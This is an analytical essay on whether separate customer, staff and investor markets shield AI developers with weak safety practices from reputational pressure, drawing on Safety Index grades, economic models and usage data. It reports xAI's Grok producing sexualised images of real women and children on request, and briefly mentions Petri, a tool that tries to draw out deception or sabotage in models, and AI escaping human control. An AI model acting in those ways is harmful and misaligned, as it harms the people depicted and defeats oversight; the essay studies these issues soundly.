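# Do separate markets shield the least careful AI developers from pressure over safety?

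## How market pressure is meant to make AI developers safer, and who lags

The race to the top is the idea that competition can make the companies that build advanced AI models more careful. Its proponents expect that when one developer is both careful and commercially successful, rivals who look reckless by comparison will lose customers, staff or political goodwill, and will copy its precautions to win them back. The phrase is mostly associated with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, around the end of 2020. In the opposite case, a race to the bottom, each company skimps on testing because the others do.

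The idea is weakest when applied to laggards, meaning developers whose safety practices are clearly weaker than those of the best-rated companies, the leaders. The term implies nothing about how capable a company's models are or what country it comes from. One objection to the race to the top is that laggards escape the penalty because they deal with customers, workers and investors who do not mind weak safety practices. Whether this objection is right depends on how the pressure is supposed to work.

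### The founders' version

In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation between co-founders that Anthropic released, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that a company that competes at the front of the industry and still behaves safely exerts a "gravitational pull" on the others. He said this pull works through the regulatory environment, the kinds of people who want to work at different places and, "even sometimes, the views of customers". He hedged the point about customers and did not mention investors. The closest thing to a claim about capital is a remark that Jack Clark, another co-founder, made to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, investors who want higher returns have a reason to back safer developers, whatever their views on safety.

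Elsewhere in the conversation, the founders compared their precautions to seat belts, which Anthropic would build and everyone else could copy. Rivals would copy the company because it was doing well, without anyone having to punish them. This could work on any rival that wants what Anthropic has, provided the safety work is part of why Anthropic succeeds. A reputational penalty is a slightly different mechanism, in which a developer loses customers, staff or capital because people think its practices are unsafe. It works only if those people care about safety.

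Amodei argues that a company that declines to build a dangerous technology proves nothing to the others about whether safety and competitiveness can go together. According to Perrigo, Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both held back. The race to the top is his attempt to change the payoffs so that caution is also in a company's own interest.

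### One turn of the cycle

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, began as a public pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safeguards for them.

First, a leading developer adopts a practice. One of Anthropic's founders and Paul Christiano, a researcher outside the company, started discussing the policy in late 2022. They first considered a single cap on the scale of models, which would stay in place until researchers had solved certain safety problems, but then moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter precautions. They wanted a third party to design the scheme because they thought other companies would be less likely to adopt one from a competitor. So Christiano announced the concept, and Anthropic published its own version within a month or two.

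Second, outsiders notice the policy. One founder recalled explaining it to US senators, who found it completely normal and asked whether it was really true that not everyone did this. That is a very favorable reaction for the regulatory channel.

The third step is that rivals lose something, and the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did publish similar policies, so the fourth step, copying, happened. But neither the founders nor Perrigo points to a contract, recruit or investor that either company lost because it lacked such a policy. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's business, notes that similar frameworks at rival laboratories do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain them. Some evidence supports that explanation. Leading developers pledged at an international summit in Seoul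 in 2024 to write such frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, places the latest round of fuller frameworks in the run-up to legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

A company worried about its reputation can also copy others by publishing a document, which is easier than changing what it does. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has a safety framework that sets thresholds, but the institute's reviewers judged them "effectively non-binding" because the framework gives nobody defined authority to act on them. In 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, raised a similar worry about the original policies, telling Perrigo that the whole process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". The leaders have since loosened their pledges to pause.

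### Safety that buyers notice and safety that they don't

A lot of confusion about the race to the top comes from using "safety" to mean two things. Product safety is protection from harms that users or buyers notice, such as abusive images, data leaks or wrong answers. Catastrophic-risk safety is protection from very large harms that fall mostly on outsiders, such as a weapon someone develops with AI help, or an AI system that escapes human control.

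Markets can do a fair amount to reduce failures that hurt the buyer, even if neither the buyer nor the developer is public-spirited. Suppose an airline uses a model to answer passengers' questions and the model invents a refund policy. The airline pays for that mistake itself, and it can test for the fault before signing a contract or change supplier afterwards. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said many of his company's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making facts up.

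Suppose the same airline can choose between two suppliers, one of which has spent months checking whether its model would help somebody make a pathogen. The checks do nothing for the airline's passengers. A catastrophe would hit both suppliers' customers and everyone else, and one airline's contract barely changes the odds of it. The airline would also struggle to tell the two suppliers apart, because a disaster that has not happened leaves no track record. Economists call a harm that falls on people outside the deal an externality. Amodei recognises this gap. He told Perrigo that Anthropic's unusual legal structure lets the company do the right thing when its business affects people "outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction". Anthropic would have little need for that structure if customers could take care of those cases.

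The two kinds overlap, since a model that deceives its user is a bad product today and might be a dangerous one later. An essay from AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, goes further and argues that the race to release new models has itself created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Its example is Petri, an automated auditor that leads another model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to bring out deception or sabotage. A third model scores the result, and developers can then work to improve that score as they would any other. The argument seems right for faults that also annoy customers, but it is much less convincing for precautions that customers never notice, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft.

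The overlap also encourages what one of the institute's reviewers criticized as "safety-washing", in which companies promote their product as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

### Who lags

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* twice a year. The institute is trying to supply the second step of the cycle, noticing. The two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The Summer 2026 edition was still current in early December 2026.

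For that edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers then each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and the standards are meant to be absolute, with no grading on a curve.

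| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | No |
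| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | n/a | No |

No company gets a high grade here, and one can count as a leader with a C. But grades drop clearly after Google DeepMind, and the six developers below it are the laggards. The three with failing grades are xAI in the United States (owned by SpaceX since February 2026 and since renamed), DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, so weak practice is not confined to one country. DeepSeek and Mistral also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's involvement.

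The domain grades roughly track the two kinds of safety. Current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and the record of serious incidents, is the closest to product safety. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. None of the nine developers scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. The best existential safety grade was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and all six laggards failed. Two of them, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still got a C- for current harms. Buyers who pay for product safety and ignore the rest would produce this pattern, but controlling future systems is also a harder problem. xAI and Mistral failed both domains, so any pressure from their buyers had not produced much product safety either.

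### What the grades miss

The grades reward disclosure, so a careful but secretive developer would do badly. The institute relies mainly on public evidence and concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, or check whether what companies publish is true. Outsiders rarely learn, for instance, how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. On governance, the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported a whistleblower or a case of retaliation at these companies. All three got an F in this area.

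That matters especially for the Chinese companies. The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* cautioned against judging them by assumptions from the United States and Britain, where voluntary self-governance and public documentation are customary, and gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to correct for this. Reviewers in 2025 credited Chinese firms for practices that domestic law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. But in 2026 the institute remarked that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect that legal environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

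In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral makes a different complaint, that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add the specific controls they need. Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with serious worries about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action. The ranking still has some use, but these points mean that the gap between a C and an F is much better evidence than the gap between 0.88 and 0.87.

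### A rough test

If the race to the top were working on the laggards, their scores should rise towards the leaders'. In December 2025 the institute saw promising signs that the next tier could narrow the gap by the following edition. That mostly didn't happen, and seven of the eight developers in both editions scored lower in Summer 2026. The leaders' losses were trivial (OpenAI's letter grade changed because of a drop of three hundredths of a point), while xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point and dropped from a D to an F.

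Some of that could be an artefact of changes in the assessment. The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, with two departures and one newcomer, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. But both indicators are in the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F, and the letter grades of both xAI and DeepSeek fell in every domain where they weren't already at F. The survey complicates the comparison more. xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026, and its score fell, while Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and its score rose. DeepSeek answered in neither year, so a change in participation can't explain its fall.

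Meta is the one encouraging case, though its results are mixed. Its grades rose for safety frameworks, information sharing, risk assessment and governance, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. A reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. Meta's clearest improvements were therefore in what it documents and discloses.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies now take part, whereas almost none were interested at the start. He may be right, but participation went from five of eight companies to five of nine over the latest two editions.

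The two sets of evidence are less than seven months apart, which is a short time for a company to change its habits. The comparison is therefore evidence against a fast race to the top, but it can't rule out a slow one.

### The adoption problem

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that competition can make AI safer. When customers are upset about an unreliable model, companies hurry to fix it. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day. Anthropic was also having trouble with trustworthiness at the time, and Adler expected that whichever company found a fix first would put pressure on the other to follow.

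But pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Adler uses the term "adoption problem" for the challenge of getting all the relevant developers to adopt practices that are safe enough. The race may not reach every developer, or it may move them all but stop before their practices are safe enough. His example is the safety framework, which Anthropic cites as a success for the race. Meta published its own 17 months after Anthropic did, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026. Even the highest-graded developer's practices may not be safe enough, since the best overall grade in the Index is a C+.

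Adler notes that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has not called the race to the top sufficient, although press coverage sometimes gives that impression. Amodei's public statements support Adler's reading. He told Perrigo in 2024 that he hoped the scaling policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) described him as arguing for both regulation and the race to the top. In an interview that November, also covered by Fortune (2025), he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Adler proposes to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for every frontier developer. The case for such a floor requires only that some capable developer escapes the race's pressure, which depends on who buys from, works for and funds the laggards.

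## The argument that separate markets protect the laggards

The argument that laggards do escape the pressure has five premises:

1. Laggards depend on different customers, staff and funders from the leaders.
2. Those customers, staff and funders do not penalise weak safety practices.
3. Laggards do not need the people who would penalise them.
4. No other pressure, such as a law or an app store's rules, crosses over to the laggards.
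5. The laggards' practices are the ones that most need to change.

The conclusion is that reputational penalties fail where they are most needed.

Premise 1 is about market segmentation, the division of buyers, workers or funders into groups that respond differently and deal with different developers. This division can arise through sorting, in which people who care about safety move to the leaders and the laggards keep those who care less.

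The first three premises cover customers, staff and funders together. A company with indifferent customers could still have engineers who threaten to quit, or lenders who worry about lawsuits. The argument therefore holds only if the markets for all three groups are separate, or if the exceptions don't matter much. One exception is enough to defeat it, provided it costs the laggard more than better safety work would.

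### A market with two hundred customers

Suppose two developers have 100 customers each, and each customer is worth $10. Eighty of the 200 would leave a developer they considered unsafe. Becoming safe costs a developer $300.

If the concerned customers are evenly mixed, each developer has 40 of them and risks losing $400 by being unsafe, so it spends the $300. Suppose instead that the leader has 70 of the concerned customers and the laggard has 10. The laggard then risks only $100, so it doesn't spend the $300, even though no customer's opinion has changed.

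But a laggard that improved could also attract new customers. Suppose 30% of the leader's 70 concerned customers would switch to the laggard if it became safe, perhaps because its model is cheaper. That's 21 people, worth $210. Together with the $100 the laggard would otherwise risk, that makes $310, which is just enough to make safety worthwhile. So separate customer bases protect a laggard only if it is also unwilling or unable to win the leader's customers, which is premise 3.

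| Situation | Concerned customers the laggard keeps | Customers it wins | Customers it loses | Gain from safety | Spends $300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 40 | 0 | 0 | $400 | Yes |
| Sorted 70 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $100 | No |
| Sorted, and 30% of the leader's concerned customers would switch | 10 | 21 | 0 | $310 | Yes |
| As above, but the laggard's 10 have already left | 0 | 24 | 0 | $240 | No |
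| Sorted, 30% would switch, but 20 of the laggard's customers dislike restrictions | 10 | 21 | 20 | $110 | No |

In the fourth row, the laggard waited too long and its ten concerned customers joined the leader. The laggard would have to win 30 of the leader's 80 customers, or 37.5%, to cover the cost. In the last row, 20 of the laggard's customers chose it because its model refuses fewer requests, and they leave when the model becomes stricter.

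The example also shows that, if we ignore the customers a laggard could win, segmentation matters only for precautions that cost between $100 and $400. The laggard would pay for anything cheaper even in the sorted market, and for nothing more expensive even in the mixed one. No developer would spend $1,000, because all 80 concerned customers together are worth only $800. The most expensive protections against catastrophe could easily cost that much, and too few buyers would then care enough to make them worth paying for, whether the market is sorted or mixed.

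Sorting can also make the leader safer. The leader has $700 at risk after sorting, so it would pay for a $500 precaution that neither developer would have bought in the mixed market. The public is better off only if the leader's extra care makes up for the laggard's carelessness.

### How a leader's success can sort the market

The race to the top can cause this sorting if it partly works. When a leader shows that it is careful, some of the laggard's concerned customers move to it. Losing them is supposed to make the laggard improve, but each customer can leave only once. In the evenly mixed market, safety is no longer worth $300 to the laggard once 11 of its 40 concerned customers have left, unless it can win some of them back. A laggard that takes a year to respond may no longer have a reason to. The customers who leave are also the ones most likely to have complained if they had stayed.

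Price changes can also offset part of one buyer's restraint. In *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) analysed markets in which some buyers care about harm to outsiders. When such a buyer gives up one unit of a harmful product, the price falls very slightly and other people buy more. Total output therefore falls by less than one unit. The drop is S′/(S′ − D′), where S′ and D′ are the slopes of the supply and demand curves, and D′ is negative because people buy less at higher prices. If supply and demand respond equally strongly to price, other buyers' extra purchases offset half of the reduction.

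When two products are equally useful but one is cleaner, buying more of the clean one raises its price and pushes another buyer towards the dirty one. Something similar could happen in AI if a leader ran short of computing power. It would have to raise prices or tighten usage limits, and its most price-sensitive customers might go to a cheaper laggard. This wouldn't happen if the leader could add capacity at a constant cost.

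AI users in the United States seem to be much less divided than the customers in the example. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. The audiences do differ, with people who mainly use Claude averaging 33 years old and those who mainly use Google's Gemini averaging 42. Of the people who ranked both on trust, 66% put Claude higher. But concern about how companies use conversation data was about the same across demographic groups, so an assistant with a different audience doesn't necessarily have less worried users.

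The audiences also overlap a lot. About 20% of the respondents had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% used it as their main assistant, so roughly nine in ten Grok users rely mostly on another company's product. This counts against premise 1, at least for consumers. It doesn't prove that losing these users would hurt xAI much, because someone who tries Grok occasionally may be worth very little to the company.

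### What economists expect when only some buyers care

Economists have studied this situation in other industries. Arora and Gangopadhyay (1995), in *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance*, modelled firms that compete for "green" consumers. Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, added the problem that these consumers are paying for a public good, a benefit that everyone shares whether or not they contributed. Cleaner air and a lower risk of an AI catastrophe are both examples.

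Besley and Ghatak assume that each consumer buys at most one unit of an ordinary product. Of these consumers, n are "caring" and also value the total amount of the public good, G. Their benefit is f(G), which rises more slowly as G grows. The other consumers are neutral. A firm that commits to θ units of the public good with every sale spends c + αθ per sale, where c is the cost of the product and α is the cost of one unit of the public good. Any firm can enter, serve the whole market and compete on price, but each must choose a single θ.

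The market therefore splits in two. Firms that serve neutral consumers charge c and provide none of the public good, because any firm that charged more would lose them to a cheaper rival. Firms that serve caring consumers charge c + αθ and choose θ so that f′(nθ) = α, which means that a single caring buyer values one more unit of the public good at exactly its cost. No firm makes a profit, so none would gain by switching to the other group of consumers. In effect, premises 1 to 3 are all true in this market, even though no firm set out to avoid the caring consumers.

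The caring consumers also buy too little. Each extra unit helps all n of them, so they would do best as a group if n × f′(G) equalled α. In the market f′(G) alone equals α, so the total doesn't depend on n, and if twice as many people cared, each would contribute half as much. Besley and Ghatak also consider buyers who get some personal satisfaction from choosing the ethical version. A larger group of these buyers would contribute more in total, but the firms with neutral customers would still provide nothing.

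As evidence of free-riding, Besley and Ghatak cite British figures from 2005 showing that 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but only about 5% consistently bought that way. Some people do pay to protect strangers, though. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) created a laboratory market in which the cheaper way of making a product harmed a third party. Many of the Swiss participants kept paying extra for the harmless version. The harm in that experiment was certain, whereas an AI buyer has to guess how much a developer's precautions reduce a small probability of harm.

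Besley and Ghatak's model differs from the AI industry in two ways. First, AI has a few large developers for whom an extra customer can be valuable, so a laggard may well want the leader's customers, and separate markets then shield it less. Second, in the model only the total amount of the public good matters, so a generous firm can make up for one that gives nothing. The shield is more worrying in AI, because extra precautions at Anthropic would do little about a pathogen that somebody designed with another company's AI.

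*Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) suggests that careful buyers can protect careless ones. A firm that sells to a mass market usually can't afford to find out which customers shop carefully, so if enough of them compare products and contract terms, it has to offer everyone a good deal. A developer that offers one model to everybody is in a similar position, so a hospital's demands could also protect a teenager who uses the same model.

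This protection depends on sellers not being able to separate their customers. Schwartz and Wilde imagine a shop with 100 customers, half of whom can recognise a good widget. The shop stocks 50 good widgets and 50 bad ones. The experts want 50 good ones and the other customers, who choose at random, take about 25 more, so the shop needs 75. If it stocks 75, the random buyers pick good ones more often and demand rises to 87.5 (the article has 86.5, an arithmetic slip). The shop can never get the mix right. Schwartz and Wilde think some shops will probably sell only good widgets and others only bad ones. So a market can segment even when every customer would prefer the good product.

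A developer can also separate its customers without losing any of them, for example by giving businesses a stricter version of its model than it uses in its consumer app. Pressure from careful buyers would then no longer protect the other customers.

There may also be too few careful buyers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested the "informed-minority hypothesis", which holds that a minority of buyers who pay attention to contract terms is enough to discipline sellers. They tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. They concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since opening them took almost no effort. I would be surprised if many chatbot users read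 safety frameworks, but news reports and corporate purchasing departments could still inform some buyers.

### Four kinds of customer who stay

Customers who keep paying a developer with weak safety practices may not care about safety, may not know about the practices, may be unable to switch, or may want a product with fewer restrictions. These four groups look the same in the developer's sales figures, but it would take very different things to change each group's behaviour.

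An indifferent buyer knows about the problem and doesn't mind. A student might read that a chatbot's developer has no plan for controlling more advanced systems, and subscribe anyway because the chatbot costs $5 less. More publicity won't change that choice. But indifference is usually a matter of degree. When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, but keeping the conversations out of training at only $2.97. Price was the main reason for 38% of their choices.

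The remedy for indifference is to change what buyers or developers pay, or to require the precaution by law. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers who choose secure products, and a way to reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers.

Uninformed buyers would object if they knew. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Out of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting their history, those who knew used an average of about 0.34 more. That is about twice the difference associated with one extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Some people may have looked up the policy because they already wanted to protect themselves, so telling the others might have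 a smaller effect.

Still, disclosure is the obvious thing to try for these buyers. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed there would be no data leak. The average bid across the whole sample was close to the label's theoretical value, though people who chose AI personalisation tended to bid more than that. But the label removed all doubt about a leak, which many real labels can't do, and it would be even harder to certify that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe.

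A captive buyer may know and care but has no practical alternative. An office worker might dislike the assistant her employer provides but have no say in choosing it. Among Zou's respondents with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot, only 28% had a personal one, and the rest got theirs through an employer or school. People who choose their own assistant can get stuck too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that switching becomes harder once a personalised AI agent has learned someone's preferences and habits. Captive buyers need an easy way to take their data to another provider, or a purchasing manager who will listen to them.

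The leader's captive customers can also protect the laggard. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (2026) uses the standard economic model in which captive buyers consider only one firm, while contested buyers choose whichever firm charges less. Suppose 53 of the leader's 70 concerned customers in the example were captive. The laggard could then win at most 17 of them, and its gain from safety would be $270, too little to make improving safety worthwhile.

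Finally, some buyers prefer fewer restrictions. A novelist may be tired of a chatbot that refuses to write violent scenes, and a security researcher may want working attack code without having to argue for it. Schwartz and Wilde note that some car buyers may likewise prefer a disposable sports car to a safer vehicle with a longer warranty. A bad safety grade can attract customers who want fewer restrictions, so disclosure could make things worse. A rule that binds every developer would work better, because no developer could then attract these customers by being more permissive. Developers could also start with precautions that don't change what the model will write, such as better security against theft.

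A well-publicised scandal would help tell these groups apart. Uninformed customers should start to leave, while indifferent ones should stay. Captive customers may complain and then leave when their contracts end. If the developer gains customers after the scandal, some people probably like what it revealed.

### What is left if a premise fails

If premise 1 fails, and leaders and laggards depend on the same people, the laggards have no special protection. They could still be careless, because those people may tolerate weak safety from everyone. Choi and colleagues show how competition can also lead to carelessness without separate markets. They model two firms that can release a new AI system immediately or test it first. An unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, but the firm responsible pays for only part of the harm, and a firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the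 market. Both firms may then release too early, even if they would earn more in total by waiting. Customers in the model don't differ in how much they care about safety, so a developer's carelessness is not in itself evidence that its customers are careless. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a company supplying a model to other firms may also underinvest in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of that work.

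Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 is true. The laggard would have its own customers and staff, but they would penalise it for poor safety just as the leader's would. The argument might then hold only for safety against catastrophic risks, where customers have little to notice or punish.

Without premise 3, the laggard has to consider customers it doesn't yet have. The argument would still apply to developers that are happy with a niche or whose owners will cover their losses. It would be much weaker for a company that wants to sell to the leaders' business customers, if those customers check how developers handle safety.

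Premise 4 is a little different, because the conclusion is only about reputational penalties. A law could force a laggard to improve even if its reputation never hurt it. The argument would then be right about reputation, but there would be much less reason to worry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Being based near such rules isn't always enough, since Mistral is in the European Union, which the Future of Life Institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. Ordinary product competition might also push laggards to improve, since AEI's argument about alignment tools doesn't require customers to care about other people.

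If premise 5 fails, separate markets may shield the laggards without adding much to the overall danger. The leaders might have the most dangerous models, and their own practices could be more urgent to fix. How much the laggards' carelessness matters depends on the kind of precaution. Careful testing for loss of control is most valuable at whichever company builds the most capable systems. But if every leader refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, that person can still go to a laggard whose model is good enough to help.

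## Whether consumers punish unsafe AI products

xAI's Grok has been through the sort of scandal that should show whether customers penalise weak safety practices. In late December 2025, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, started asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared almost naked. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* also cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images on X in 24 hours. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

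On 9 January, X limited some of the image tools to paying users. It later announced further curbs, and Grok's account on X stopped producing sexualized images. But the Grok chatbot still made them on request in early February, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that by April the curbs seemed to have slowed but not stopped the flow of abusive material.

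This was a failure of product safety, but the user got the image he asked for, and the person harmed was the one in the photograph. A customer who left Grok over the scandal would mostly have been doing so for someone else's sake, so this is a fairly demanding test of premise 2.

### Grok gained users during the scandal

Reuters, using estimates from the app-tracking firm Apptopia, put Grok's US market share at 14% in December and 17.8% in January. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), one of Apptopia's monthly briefs, gives 12% and 15.2%. The figures seem to differ because they cover different sets of apps. Reuters's January shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so they apparently leave out every other chatbot. When the brief's January figures are recalculated for those three apps, Grok's share is 17.7%.

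The table uses Apptopia's wider measure, the share of people in the United States who use one of the seven leading chatbot apps on a given day.

| Month | Grok | Claude | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 12% | Under 2% | The first images spread on X |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | About 1.5% | The images flood X, which then restricts the tools |
| February 2026 | 15.3% | About 4% | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes to a head |
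| March 2026 | 13.5% | 10% | The backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal continues |

Grok was already growing before people knew about the images. Its share rose from 8% in September to 12% in December, according to Apptopia's April brief, or about 1.3 points a month. In January it rose by 3.2 points. Grok would probably have gained about one of those points anyway, but its earlier growth doesn't explain the other two.

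Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that he suspected promotion inside X was the biggest reason. X puts Grok in its navigation bar and bundles it with some paid subscriptions. Indicator also counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth and features. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) only partly supports this explanation. Fewer than 1% of sessions on the X app led straight to a session on the Grok app, although that proportion had doubled since December. The share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters. Neither measure shows how many people downloaded Grok out of curiosity after reading about the scandal in a newspaper.

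Some new users probably came to make images. An xAI executive told staff in February that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure Google had recently posted for its own tool. Many of the images must have been harmless, but image-making was clearly a large part of Grok's appeal.

Later download figures fit this explanation quite well. AppMagic, another tracking firm, estimated that downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today, which relayed these estimates from The Wall Street Journal, linked the drop to the new limits on free users. The size of the January peak is uncertain, since Similarweb counted only about 16 million downloads that month, according to Aigazine (2026). But Apptopia's September brief also shows US downloads falling every month from February to July.

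Downloads only measure new users, though, and existing users stayed longer. SpaceX reported that about 117 million people a month used Grok's features at the end of March, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Use fell more sharply later. By Apptopia's July brief, Grok's daily US users had fallen 28.2% since April, and its share was down to 8.7%. (The share would be about 10% on the old basis, which excluded Meta AI.) Frequent users were more likely to stay, and casual users left.

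That timing counts against the idea that disgust drove people away. Disgusted users would probably have left in January, when the pictures were widely reported, but the share of US users who stopped using the app fell from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026. The quarterly average could mask a burst of departures in January, but not a very large one.

Competition is at least as good an explanation for the spring decline. The share of Grok users who also used Claude rose 171% between January and May, to 11.1%, according to Apptopia's June brief. Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and ordered a rebuild. When the company released a new model in August, US downloads of Grok rose 16.6% in a month, so the scandal didn't stop people from trying it.

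Grok's users may also have been less likely than most to be shocked by the images. In February, 82% of its weekly US users were men, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, and the images were mostly of women. If few of Grok's customers could imagine themselves in the images, this would be a case of market segmentation. But that is a guess, because the trackers don't record why users stay.

For the same reason, these figures can't show whether users were indifferent or whether new arrivals hid the departure of those who objected. If 100 people leave in disgust and 150 arrive out of curiosity, the app gains 50 users, just as it would if 50 arrived and nobody left. The figures also leave out people who use Grok inside X. They do rule out a large and immediate exodus.

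Losing users might not have cost xAI much anyway. According to Fortune (2026), only 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users paid for it, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI and found that 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers* (2026) takes these numbers from the same Wall Street Journal report. If the scandal drove away paying customers, others replaced them. The new paywall for images didn't bring a lasting increase in paying customers either. PC Gamer notes that xAI has kept its "spicy" modes, with age restrictions and further safeguards. xAI evidently still expects some customers to want fewer restrictions.

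### Claude's surge and the boycott of ChatGPT

Seven weeks after X's first restrictions, consumers did react strongly to an AI company's conduct. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and OpenAI then announced its own Pentagon deal. On 28 February, Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), using data from the tracking firm Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from one day to the next and one-star reviews rose 775%. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

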